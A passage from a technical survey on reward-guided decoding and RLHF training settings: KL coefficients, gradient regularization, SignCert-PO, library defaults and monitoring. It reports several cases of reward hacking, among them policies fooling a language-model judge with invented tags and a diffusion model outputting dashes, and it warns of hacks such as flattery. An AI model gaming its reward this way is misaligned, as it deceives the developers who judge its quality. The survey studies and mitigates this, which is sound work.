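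Exact soft values prevent this accumulation. The intermediate gains and losses cancel, so the log odds between two complete responses change by exactly λ times the difference in their final rewards, regardless of length. This cancellation isn't guaranteed when the scores come from a reward model trained only on complete responses.

*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) found a related effect in a method that uses no reward model and instead guides a model away from a weaker set of predictions. Scoring multiple-choice options worked best at a guidance strength of about 0.5. Generating text worked only at about 0.2 to 0.3, because early changes affected everything that followed.

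### What happens as the weight rises

The clearest case of reward hacking comes from *TESS 2* (2025), a diffusion language model, which refines a whole response over many steps instead of writing from left to right. At each step, the program calculates how to change the text to raise its reward. A guidance weight of 0.25 improved the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, by about 3 points, and somewhat higher weights still helped a little. At much higher weights, the model produced mostly dashes, which earned high rewards.

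Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, measured both proxy reward and quality, which another language model judged independently from 1 to 5. They varied the number of reward-increasing adjustments at each step rather than the weight, but more adjustments also strengthen guidance. The table gives results with a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on prompts from two benchmarks. The proxy reward is for the best of four responses.

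| Adjustments per step | RM-Bench: proxy reward | RM-Bench: judged quality | RewardBench 2: proxy reward | RewardBench 2: judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.05 | 4.09 | 3.74 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 5.44 | 4.09 | 4.07 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 5.86 | 4.12 | 4.13 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 6.06 | 4.14 | 4.55 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 5.71 | 4.05 | 4.90 | 4.29 |

On RewardBench 2, the proxy reward rose by 1.16 while judged quality barely changed. The paper describes judged quality as collapsing after four adjustments, but on RM-Bench it fell by only 0.09, with standard errors of about 0.05. These results are clearer evidence that the optimization was wasted than that it caused harm.

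Fluency can deteriorate much faster. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) tested classifier-free guidance, which uses no reward model and instead amplifies the effect of an instruction on the model's predictions. It measured perplexity, or how poorly another language model predicts the text, where lower usually means more fluent. On all seven tasks, perplexity was lowest at a weight of 0.5. For sentiment control, it fell from 84 without guidance to 31 at that weight. At a weight of 4, perplexity was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum, depending on the task. The model also followed the instruction less successfully on most tasks at high weights, because the guidance overshot.

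Diversity doesn't always fall as guidance gets stronger. Rashid and colleagues (2024) varied the reward weight λ from 0.5 to 2.5 on summarization and scored the results with a separate reward model. When decoding was limited to the ten most probable tokens at each step, the average reward rose from −0.02 to 3.88 at λ = 2, then fell to 2.65 at λ = 2.5. With fifteen tokens, it was still rising at 2.5, although the paper's text gives 2 as the best setting throughout. With ten tokens, the overlap in wording between responses to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed between 0.26 and 0.28 as λ rose to 2. The diversity results don't include λ = 2.5, where the reward fell.

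The method matters more than the weight here. In the 2025 comparison by Rashid and colleagues, responses to dialogue prompts overlapped by 0.29 without guidance, 0.24 with their method, and 0.86 with CARDS, which relies on a reward threshold. The two methods had similar average rewards (1.80 and 1.92).

There is little evidence about safety. Only one of the five questions that Tejaswi and colleagues' judge answered was about harmful content, so a decline on that question might not show in the average. Mudgal and colleagues combined helpfulness and harmlessness in a single win rate, and they warn that alignment techniques improved safety inconsistently. Fluent text that exploits the reward model, such as flattery or false confidence, would be more worrying than a page of dashes because it is harder to notice, and these sweeps did not measure it separately. Khalaf and colleagues have a method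 for finding the point where hacking begins, but they demonstrated it on best-of-n and its variants, not on a weight that acts at every token.

### Ways to limit guidance

One simple control is to use the reward to choose only among tokens that are already plausible under the reference policy. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for following system prompts, does this to protect fluency. The restriction excludes bizarre tokens, but it would not have prevented the drift in the flattery example, where every word was plausible.

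Normalizing the values among the candidate tokens removes the hidden reward scale. But trivial differences then count as much as large ones, as they do when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Capping each token's reward avoids this problem, and it prevented hacking in the Qwen3-8B experiment by Wang, Lin and colleagues described earlier.

Guiding in blocks reduces the number of decisions. Mudgal and colleagues draw K continuations of M tokens, keep the one with the highest value, and repeat. As in best-of-n, the reward scale has no effect. But the effect of selection accumulates across blocks, so the KL divergence can be as high as the best-of-n bound for K samples multiplied by the number of blocks. For a 256-token response with K = 4, this limit is 5.1 nats with blocks of 32 tokens and 0.64 nats with a single block. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025)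 notes that once a block is long enough to hold the whole response, the method becomes best-of-n.

When the reward was response length, block guidance with K = 6 achieved about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-n with 50 samples. For helpfulness and harmlessness, guidance at every token barely improved on the other methods, while block guidance helped substantially. Longer blocks, up to the 32-token maximum tested, generally gave a better win rate for the same KL divergence, but best-of-n was better still. One likely reason is that unfinished text is hard to judge. Even on complete responses, the value models matched human preferences only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the original reward model.

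The weight can also vary from token to token. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* applies full strength only when the two most probable tokens are close, and reduces it when one is clearly more probable. This kept accuracy above the unguided level at maximum strengths from 0.5 to 1.0, a range in which a fixed strength overshot. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) trains a policy to adjust the strength as a diffusion language model generates text. Developers then have to choose how much the policy's reward should favor control over fluency, and the best balance differed by task. Making negative text positive needed more weight on control, but making positive text negative was so easy that more weight on fluency worked better.

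In image generation, *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (Kim, Gouk and Hospedales, 2025) uses the reward to adjust only the model's internal representation of an empty prompt, so that optimisation can't raise the reward by adding meaningless noise to the image. The paper reports high target rewards while scores from other reward models held up.

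Developers can also choose λ by the KL divergence it produces over the whole response. In the flattery example with fourfold scores, a divergence of only 0.07 nats per choice added up to 15 nats over the whole response. Mudgal and colleagues focus on results below 10 nats because earlier work had found signs of over-optimization beyond that, but they did not test 10 nats as a safety limit.

Zhou and colleagues reduced the KL divergence by replacing average values with soft ones. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems, followed by the KL divergence (in nats) in parentheses.

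| | Unguided | Average values | Soft values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 77.8% (6.4) | 78.4% (2.7) |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 84.5% (7.4) | 85.1% (3.7) |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 24.9% (15.3) | 27.1% (7.1) |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 45.3% (26.8) | 46.7% (8.7) |

Soft values gave slightly higher accuracy at half the KL divergence or less. When Zhou and colleagues raised λ further on GSM8K, the KL divergence with average values rose sharply and accuracy fell below the unguided model's, while soft values were more stable. The new formula may not explain all of the difference, because they also trained their value model with a different loss and on text generated under guidance. The reward was the correctness of the final answer, so the experiment shows how to guide a model efficiently when the reward is sound. It doesn't show how to keep a model from exploiting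 a flawed reward.

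## Does training toward flat regions of the reward reduce hacking?

Two models can earn the same average reward, yet a small change to their parameters may lower one model's reward far more than the other's. The first model is in a sharp region of the reward, and the second is in a flat one. Several methods steer training toward flat regions, on the theory that hacks tend to lie in sharp ones. In the most direct test, a method called gradient regularization led to less hacking and better results than a KL penalty did. It is less certain that flatness causes the improvement, partly because the usual measures of flatness depend on reward scale.

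### Flat regions and concentrated outputs

Flatness is different from the concentration of a model's outputs, and a model with very concentrated outputs can lie in a very flat region of the reward. Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and gives a correct answer worth 1 with probability p = σ(θ), and otherwise a wrong answer worth 0. Its average reward is p, and the slope of that reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the outputs are most varied and the slope is steepest, at 0.25. At p = 0.999, the model nearly always gives the same answer and the slope is only about 0.001.

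*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) found that training toward flatness can preserve variety in a model's answers. At regular intervals, the method moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that hurts the training objective most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. The distance varies with prompt difficulty and training stage. After this training, random changes to the model's parameters raised its loss by 0.06, compared with 0.44 after ordinary GRPO. Average pass@256 in mathematics, which reflects variety, rose by 1.2 to 3.4 points in all six combinations of model and algorithm, while pass@1 barely changed. These tests did not measure hacking.

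### Why hacks might be fragile

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* links flatness to the accuracy of the proxy reward. In a flat region, small changes to the policy's parameters barely lower the average proxy reward. These changes also alter the policy's responses only slightly, so similar responses should get similar proxy scores. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, and two nearly identical responses get very different proxy scores, at least one of the scores is wrong. A policy in a flat region should rarely produce such pairs.

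The paper puts a number on the error. Suppose a share P of the policy's response pairs are near-identical but have proxy scores more than K apart, while their true rewards differ by at most m. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss is then above the lowest possible loss by at least

2P(σ(K) − σ(m))²

With P = 0.1, K = 3 and m = 0.5, the excess is at least 0.022 nats. Sharp pairs guarantee some error, but a reward model without them can still be inaccurate. For example, a reward model that gives every flattering answer the same high score is wrong across a flat region. The researchers warn that their method could favor such regions and even cause hacking, although they did not observe this.

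The proof also assumes that responses are points in a continuous space. It uses a Gaussian policy, which draws each response from a bell curve of fixed width around an average response, and a proxy reward whose slope changes smoothly. Language models choose discrete tokens, and changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The paper acknowledges that the true reward may not change gradually in reasoning tasks. The theory is therefore more a reason to try the method than a guarantee that it works.

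### How gradient regularization works

The method subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the reward's gradient, so steep slopes cost the policy something. Computing the penalty's own gradient exactly would be expensive, so the program approximates it:

1. It generates and scores responses, then computes the gradient of the training loss, g₁.
2. It temporarily moves the parameters by εg₁, which makes the loss slightly worse, and computes a second gradient, g₂, from the same responses.
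3. It restores the parameters and updates them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty and ε the length of the temporary step. If the slope is the same at both points, the update is ordinary. With one parameter, the correction shrinks the update where the reward rises faster and faster, as it might when a policy discovers a hack, and enlarges it near a maximum. At an exact maximum, the gradient is zero whether the peak is sharp or flat, so the penalty can only affect training before the policy gets there or through the noise in each batch.

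Unlike a KL penalty, gradient regularization doesn't hold the policy near the reference policy, and the researchers used it on its own. It adds little training time. In one mathematics setup, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The paper also argues that resetting the reference policy indirectly regularizes the gradient. In a run with the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia, the gradient spiked after each reset, then shrank later in the stage along with the reward model's loss and the sharpness. The researchers measured sharpness as the largest drop in reward over 32 random changes to the parameters.

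### Results with learned and verifiable rewards

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with three kinds of reward. For general instructions, the reward came from a model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, and GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the final responses. For grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), the reward came from either an answer key or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives win rates against reference responses for general instructions and true accuracy for GSM8K.

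| Source of reward, policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Answer key, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Answer key, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
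| Language model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The language model judge produced the clearest hacking. Without a penalty, policies learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented tags, and the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. A KL penalty prevented this collapse, and gradient regularization did better. But the researchers tuned the KL coefficient only for the reward model experiments and reused a value from them for mathematics, so the first three rows give a fairer comparison. When they repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter reward model experiment three times with new starting models and reward models, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Reference resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model.

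The answer key results depend partly on the relative scale of two rewards. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, while following the format earned up to 3. Without regularization, the smaller policy concentrated on format. Gradient regularization gave higher accuracy and slightly worse formatting. Reducing the points for format might have had a similar effect, but the paper doesn't report an experiment that tests this.

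### When a small change in the reward model flips the update

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) studies robustness to changes in the reward model's parameters, whereas flatness here means robustness to changes in the policy's parameters. The paper focuses on the sign of the advantage, which decides whether training encourages or discourages a response. If a tiny change to the reward model would flip that sign, the update is hard to trust.

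A typical reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, its features, and adds them up with learned weights. Let A be a response's advantage without division by the standard deviation, and d the distance between its features and the group's average features. The smallest change to the weights that flips the sign has length

Δ = |A| / d

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − t/Δ, where t is a threshold. With t = 0.1, a response with A = 2 and d = 10 has Δ = 0.2, so its advantage is halved to 1. A response with A = 0.2 and d = 4 has Δ = 0.05, so its advantage becomes −0.2. Training then discourages this second response even though the reward model slightly favored it, an effect the paper mostly describes as down-weighting. The program sets t so that the advantage changes sign for a chosen share of each batch, between 10% and 50% in the experiments.

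The table compares the method with Dr. GRPO, which it builds on. A stronger "gold" model supplied the training preferences and judged the trained policies' outputs against reference responses.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
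| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO helped most where Dr. GRPO hacked its reward. Much of the 39-point gain in the first row came from avoiding Dr. GRPO's late decline, because Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8% during training, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty, since both methods collapsed when β was only 0.001.

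Most of the gain also doesn't depend on the reward model's features. A simpler version that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3%, achieving 85% of the full method's improvement over Dr. GRPO. Discounting near-ties therefore explains more of the result than the reward model's geometry does.

Keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate doesn't always produce a better policy. Ono and colleagues also trained the Pythia 1B reward model on 2.3 million comparisons, by which point it was overfitting. At one setting, SignCert-PO raised the reward model's average accuracy during training from 59.8% to 69.2%, but the policy's win rate fell from 64.1% to 43.0%. All six settings they tried with this reward model gave lower win rates than Dr. GRPO.

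### Does reward scale confound the results?

Multiplying the reward by four multiplies its gradient by four and the squared length of the gradient by 16. If J is the average reward and G the length of its gradient, the regularized objective becomes

4J − 16γG² = 4(J − 4γG²)

Quadrupling the rewards therefore makes gradient regularization four times as strong relative to the reward, but makes a KL penalty only a quarter as strong. A value of γ, like a value of β, is hard to interpret without the reward scale.

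The gradient regularization experiments didn't remove this dependence. They used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The program clipped g₁ and g₂ at a length of 10 and the combined gradient at 1, and the Adam optimizer rescaled the updates. These steps limit the size of an update, but they don't generally keep the balance between reward and penalty constant. But within each comparison, every method started with the same proxy reward, so a difference in the original reward scale can't explain why gradient regularization performed better.

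Scale is a bigger problem for the evidence about mechanism. In the language model judge experiment, the gradient grew as hacking began. That fits a move into a sharp region, but the gradient would also grow if hacked responses scored far above the others in their group, because the advantages would be larger. If every response in a group earned the same score, the reward gradient would be zero, even if all of them were hacks.

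The reward model's loss has a similar weakness. The loss on a wrongly ranked pair is 3.05 nats if the scores are 3 apart, but only 0.85 if they are 0.3 apart. Loss can therefore fall because the policy's responses have more similar scores, even if the reward model ranks them no better. In one experiment, strong gradient regularization reduced this loss below its starting value, while a KL penalty and resets did not. The result is encouraging, but accuracy on pairs would have been a cleaner measure.

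The other two methods handle scale better. SignCert-PO's threshold grows in proportion to the rewards, so multiplying the rewards by four leaves its weights unchanged. *Flat-RLVR* normalizes rewards within each group and moves the parameters a distance that doesn't depend on the gradient's length.

### Flatness or smaller updates?

Slower training seems unlikely to be the only reason gradient regularization reduces hacking, though penalizing large gradients could slow training down. Gradient regularization worked best with a higher learning rate than the KL runs used, and in the three repetitions it reached its stopping point in 9 to 22 minutes, compared with 20 to 41 for the KL penalty. At similar proxy rewards, reference resets also gave a clearly higher true reward than a single stage with a weaker KL penalty, so less optimization of the proxy can't explain that difference.

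But the main results for gradient regularization don't compare policies at equal distances from the starting model, or with updates of equal size. The sharpness measurements come from a run with resets, not from the runs with explicit regularization. A small ablation also fits the theory poorly. In principle, the program should generate new responses after the temporary step, but doing so gave a best win rate of 53.0%, compared with 58.4% when it reused the old ones. Each setting had only one run.

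Smaller updates are a more plausible explanation for some related results. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (Le, Ngo Van and colleagues, 2025) measures sharpness by the length of the gradient and gives less weight to tokens likely to produce large gradients, so its gains could come from either flatness or smaller updates. In *Flat-RLVR*'s programming test, pass@1 was 42.3% for the original model, 54.5% for the flat model and 56.7% for the GRPO model, and pass@256 was 91.5%, 89.6% and 85.6% respectively. The flat model fell between the other two on both measures, and stopping GRPO early might have given a similar result.

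Another option is to flatten the reward model itself. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that sharper reward landscapes were associated with lower human preference for the images, and that using gradients from a flattened reward model improved alignment. Most of its evaluation relied on scores from other models, and its human study had only 17 evaluators.

Evolution strategies build flatness into the objective. At each step, the program adds random noise to many copies of the model, scores each copy, and moves the parameters toward the copies that did best. It therefore maximizes the average reward over a neighborhood of parameters, and a narrow spike adds little to that average. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, normalized the scores at every step, which removes the effect of reward scale. When they trained models to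 give concise answers, the models trained with reinforcement learning tended to hack the reward unless training included a penalty, while those trained with evolution strategies behaved reasonably without one. The researchers attribute this difference to the averaging, but the two methods also differ in how they explore and generate responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate flatness. Varying only the amount of noise would be a more direct test.

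## How should these settings be chosen and reported?

Developers should choose the KL coefficient relative to the measured spread of the reward, and report both numbers. Published recipes often give the coefficient without the spread, and training software uses default values for any settings a developer doesn't specify.

### What the libraries do by default

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, has different defaults for its two main reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. For PPO, *PPO Trainer* lists a KL coefficient β of 0.05 with reward normalization off, so the effective temperature depends entirely on the reward model. The swift library has the same two defaults. For GRPO, *TRL documentation* lists a β of 0, with rewards divided by the group's standard deviation. verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* lists the KL penalty as off by default, with a β of 0.001 if the developer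 turns it on. The temperature in the last column comes from nano-verl, which shares verl's setting names.

| | TRL, PPO | TRL, GRPO | verl |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient (β) | 0.05 | 0 | Off (0.001 if on) |
| Place of the penalty | Reward | Loss | Either |
| Reward scaling | None | Group standard deviation | Group standard deviation, with GRPO |
| Limit on the probability ratio (ε) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
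| Sampling temperature in training | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 (nano-verl) |

Neither TRL configuration has a setting that caps the reward. A developer who wants a cap has to write it into the reward function.

The KL penalty alone can involve several options. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* lists an initial coefficient, a target and a horizon for adjusting it automatically, a choice of KL estimator, and a switch that moves the penalty into the loss. Shah and colleagues got their best results by using the K1 estimator in the reward, and they list a different set of options for doing this in each of three libraries.

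Defaults also change between versions. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user's GRPO run ended with a KL divergence of 0.00055 and a loss of 0.000022. These values fit the default β of 0.04 mentioned in a reply. A script that never sets β would have trained with a KL penalty then, but would train without one under the later default.

An algorithm's name doesn't specify how rewards are normalized either. In TRL, "GRPO" means dividing by the group's standard deviation. InclusionAI's *grpo series*, part of the documentation for the AReaL library, lists GRPO as using the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch. These two versions treat near-ties very differently.

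### What published recipes state

Hugging Face's *Paper Index* translates published recipes into TRL settings. The table covers six of these recipes from 2025. A dash means the index leaves that setting at TRL's default, though the original paper may specify a value.

| Recipe | β | Reward scaling | Ratio limit (ε) | Group size | Sampling temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001 | – | 10 | 16 | – |
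| INTELLECT-2 | 0.001 | – | 0.2 | 16 | – |
| DAPO | 0 | – | 0.2 down, 0.28 up | 16 | – |
| Dr. GRPO | 0 | – | – | 8 | – |
| GSPO | 0 | – | 0.0003 down, 0.0004 up | – | – |
| Lite PPO | 0 | Batch standard deviation | – | 8 | 0.99 |

None of the six configurations includes the spread of the rewards. The spread matters less for the four recipes that set β to zero, because there it changes at most the size of the updates. The 2026 recipes that Lambert discusses, from GLM-5 to Kimi K3, also train without a KL penalty. Hugging Face cites a GitHub comment as the source for GSPO's β of 0.

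The ratio limits are hard to compare because they apply to different quantities. DeepSeek-R1's limit of 10 lets a single token become 11 times as likely before clipping stops the reward from pushing it further. GSPO's upper limit of 0.0004 is tens of thousands of times smaller, but it applies to the average ratio per token over a whole response, so a response of 1,000 tokens can become about 1.5 times as likely.

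Hugging Face's configuration for Dr. GRPO shows how easily a default can override part of a method. It selects the Dr. GRPO loss but leaves on the division by the group's standard deviation, which TRL applies by default and Dr. GRPO is meant to drop. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* includes the setting for this division in its list of changes needed for Dr. GRPO.

Example values can mislead too. Skywork-OR1, another 2025 recipe, raises the weight of an entropy bonus whenever the policy's entropy per token is at or below a target. Hugging Face's example sets the target at 5 nats, with a note to tune it for the model. The small programming model that Jin and colleagues trained started at about 1 nat per token. With the example's target, the bonus's weight would keep rising until that model's outputs were far more random than at the start.

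### Setting the effective temperature

Suppose β is 0.05 and the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy is 0.5. At the ideal optimum, if one response scores one standard deviation higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e^(0.5/0.05) = e^10, or about 22,000. If the developer switches to a reward model with a standard deviation of 2, the factor becomes e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. The optimization pressure is then four times as strong, even if both models rank every response identically. To keep the old pressure, the developer would have to raise β to 0.2.

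Both settings are extreme. If the rewards are normally distributed, the two optimal policies are 800 and 50 nats from the reference policy, whereas picking the best of 60,000 responses gives a policy only about 10 nats away. Real training runs usually end long before reaching such an optimum, so at this default the learning rate and the length of training probably do more than β to limit how far the policy moves.

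A safer procedure has four steps:

1. Draw several responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the reference policy, at the sampling temperature that training will use. Compute the variance of the scores for each prompt, average the variances and take the square root. With 200 prompts and 8 responses to each, the result is accurate to about 2% if the scores are roughly normal and equally spread on every prompt.
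2. Choose an effective temperature T and set β to T times that spread. Repeat the measurement whenever the reward model, the prompts or the reference policy changes.
3. Sweep T instead of β. For normally distributed rewards, values of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 correspond to optimal policies 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 nats from the reference.
4. Choose the setting and the stopping point with an evaluator that training did not optimize against.

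The first step uses the spread within each prompt because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't affect training. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each prompt, and the average scores for different prompts have a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation of all the scores pooled together is about 2.06, and a β based on it would be about four times too large. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* logs the standard deviation of rewards within each batch. As documented, that figure can mix the two kinds of variation, and after the first update it no longer describes the reference policy.

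Other constants in the reward need the same treatment. TRL's PPO guide recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from responses that don't end properly, and its example uses 1 point. That is half a standard deviation with the first reward model above and two standard deviations with the second. Even verifiers use different scales. One example reward function in Hugging Face's GRPO guide gives 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, while another gives 1 and −1. At the same β, the 1 and −1 scale halves the effective temperature unless the software normalizes the rewards.

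Three common setups need a different approach:

- If the software divides by the group's standard deviation and puts the penalty in the loss, the spread is already 1 in every group. The developer can sweep β directly, but the pressure relative to the raw scores still varies by prompt.
- With a pass-or-fail verifier, Dymetman's target pass rate gives β without a sweep.
- With β at zero, the sweep has to vary the learning rate or the number of steps, and KL divergence becomes the scale on which to compare runs.

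A full sweep may be unnecessary. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, so a single run with a weak penalty and many saved checkpoints may approximate several runs with different penalties.

A developer can also let the software adjust β toward a target KL divergence. verl still has a controller for this, but Kwa and colleagues' warning about fixed KL targets applies.

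Choosing among checkpoints is a form of best-of-n. Suppose a sweep produces 30 equally good checkpoints, and a judge compares each with the starting model on 800 prompts. Each measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate will look about 3.6 points better than it is. Scoring that checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias, but not any bias in the judge. For best-of-n itself, HedgeTune uses trusted scores to choose n or λ. The PAR experiments showed that the stopping point can matter more than the reward's shape.

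### What to monitor

No single measurement detects every failure, and some of the usual ones look normal during reward hacking. Hugging Face's PPO guide says the reward after the KL penalty "should keep going up" if training works as intended, but it also goes up while a policy exploits its reward model.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward against independent judgment | Reward hacking | Errors that the judge shares |
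| KL divergence from the reference policy | Large overall drift, software faults | Rare but extreme changes |
| Entropy and distinct answers | Mode collapse | Whether the varied answers are good |
| Highest rewards and their frequency | Rare, overrated responses | Errors that nobody has sampled yet |
| Share of responses at a cap | Loss of the training signal | Whether those responses are good or hacked |

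The first comparison is the most direct, but its accuracy depends on how independent the judge is of the reward model. Suppose training raises the proxy reward by 2 points, of which 1 is real improvement and 1 is error. A judge that shares none of the error measures a gain of 1. A judge that shares half of it measures 1.5, and one that shares all of it measures 2, which makes the proxy look sound. A judge is likely to share errors if it learned from the same comparisons as the reward model or supplied those comparisons. In the gradient regularization experiments on general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano both provided the training preferences and judged the results, so the evaluation couldn't reveal that model's biases.

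Using a judge from another developer helps only if the two models have different biases, and many judges favor long answers. A better test is to add padding or flattery to good responses and check whether the judge's score rises. Checking against known answers and a small sample of careful human ratings is slower, but it can reveal errors that all the models share.

Training runs without a KL penalty often don't log KL divergence, although measuring it matters most in those runs. According to Hugging Face's GRPO guide, the trainer logs it only if the penalty coefficient β isn't zero, and at zero the library doesn't load the reference model. Developers can still compute it from saved checkpoints. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 run that Lambert shows with β at zero, the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. Lambert describes this as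 healthy and says that a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model. *RL's Razor* also found that KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier abilities (R² = 0.96).

Measuring KL divergence or entropy doesn't replace testing a model's quality. Shah and colleagues investigated why K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss. They found that the better model had lower entropy and a larger reversed KL divergence from the reference policy, but concluded that these differences don't directly explain its better performance.

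Reports should also state the unit of entropy. TRL's PPO logs include two entropy figures, one summed over the tokens of a response and the other averaged over them. The sum halves if responses become half as long, even if the entropy per token is unchanged. For short questions, the number of distinct answers is easier to interpret, and a program can count it by drawing ten responses per prompt. Accuracy can't replace either measure. *Evaluation Blindness* cites a deployed system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

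To check reward tails, developers should save and read the highest-scoring responses from each stage. An average can miss a response that scores far above the rest, and a standard deviation can miss it too if it is rare. But finding no flaws in a sample doesn't rule out very rare ones. If none of 30,000 responses has a given flaw, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

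A rising share of responses at a cap can mean that training has succeeded, that the cap is too low, or that the policy has found a hack that always reaches it. In each case, the training signal weakens. If each response has an independent 90% chance of reaching the cap, 43% of groups of eight will contain only capped responses, and the centered advantages in those groups will all be zero. PAR has no hard cap, but developers can track the share of rewards above 0.95. According to Hugging Face, TRL lets a reward function log its own measurements, so logging either share takes little work.

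### Why safety results depend on temperature and n

Sampling temperature changes how often a model gives its rarer responses, so a test at one temperature measures a different distribution from the one that users may see. Suppose a model's first token decides between a refusal and a harmful answer, and the harmful answer has a probability of 1% at temperature 1. Temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T:

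| Sampling temperature | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer in one response | 0% | 0.14% | 1% | 2.8% |
| At least one in 100 responses | 0% | 13% | 63% | 94% |

This model would appear perfectly safe in a test with greedy decoding. Changing the temperature alters the probabilities of the rarest behaviors by the largest factors. Raising it from 1 to 1.3 makes a one-in-a-million choice about 24 times as likely, but a one-in-a-hundred choice less than 3 times as likely. The effect can be larger over a whole response, which involves many choices, and an early token can change everything that follows.

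The training temperature matters for the same reason. TRL's PPO trainer samples at 0.7 by default, so it rarely scores responses that become more common when a user samples at 1.0. Shah and colleagues evaluated their models at the temperature used in training, which makes a comparison of training methods cleaner but leaves other temperatures untested.

Best-of-n can raise or lower the rate of harmful answers, depending on the reward model. In the table's example at temperature 1 and n = 100, it would return the harmful answer for 63% of prompts if the reward model always scored that answer above the refusal, and almost never if the reward model always scored the refusal higher. At temperature 0 all the candidates are the same, so n has no effect.

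In two recent studies, a test at a small n would have missed declines in safety or accuracy that appeared at a larger n. Safety violations nearly doubled between n = 30 and n = 75 in the group of robot tasks that Khattar and colleagues singled out after the experiment, and accuracy on BigBench-Hard had collapsed by n = 512 with Yu and colleagues' reward model.

A test on single responses gives an upper limit on the rate of harmful responses under best-of-n. If none of 1,000 responses is harmful, the true rate for single responses is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Since best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, the rate at n = 64 is below about 19%. That limit is too loose to be reassuring, so developers should test the system with the n, temperature and selection method it will use. If users can change the temperature, the test should cover the whole permitted range.

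### A minimal reporting list

The following details would let a reader work out how strongly a run followed its reward and which failures its authors could have seen.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The reward's standard deviation within prompts under the reference policy, for each reward, with any weights | β has no fixed meaning without it |
| β and its schedule, the KL estimator, whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss, and any reference resets | The same β can have different effects |
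| Every normalization and cap, in order, and whether each uses the group, the batch or a running average | These steps can cancel a change in scale, magnify noise or undo a bound |
| Ratio and gradient limits, group size, learning rate, number of steps and library version | They determine how far training gets toward its optimum |
| Proxy reward, independent score and KL divergence throughout the run, and how the authors chose the checkpoint | A final score alone can hide an earlier peak |
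| Entropy per token and distinct answers per prompt, before and after training | Accuracy doesn't reveal collapse |
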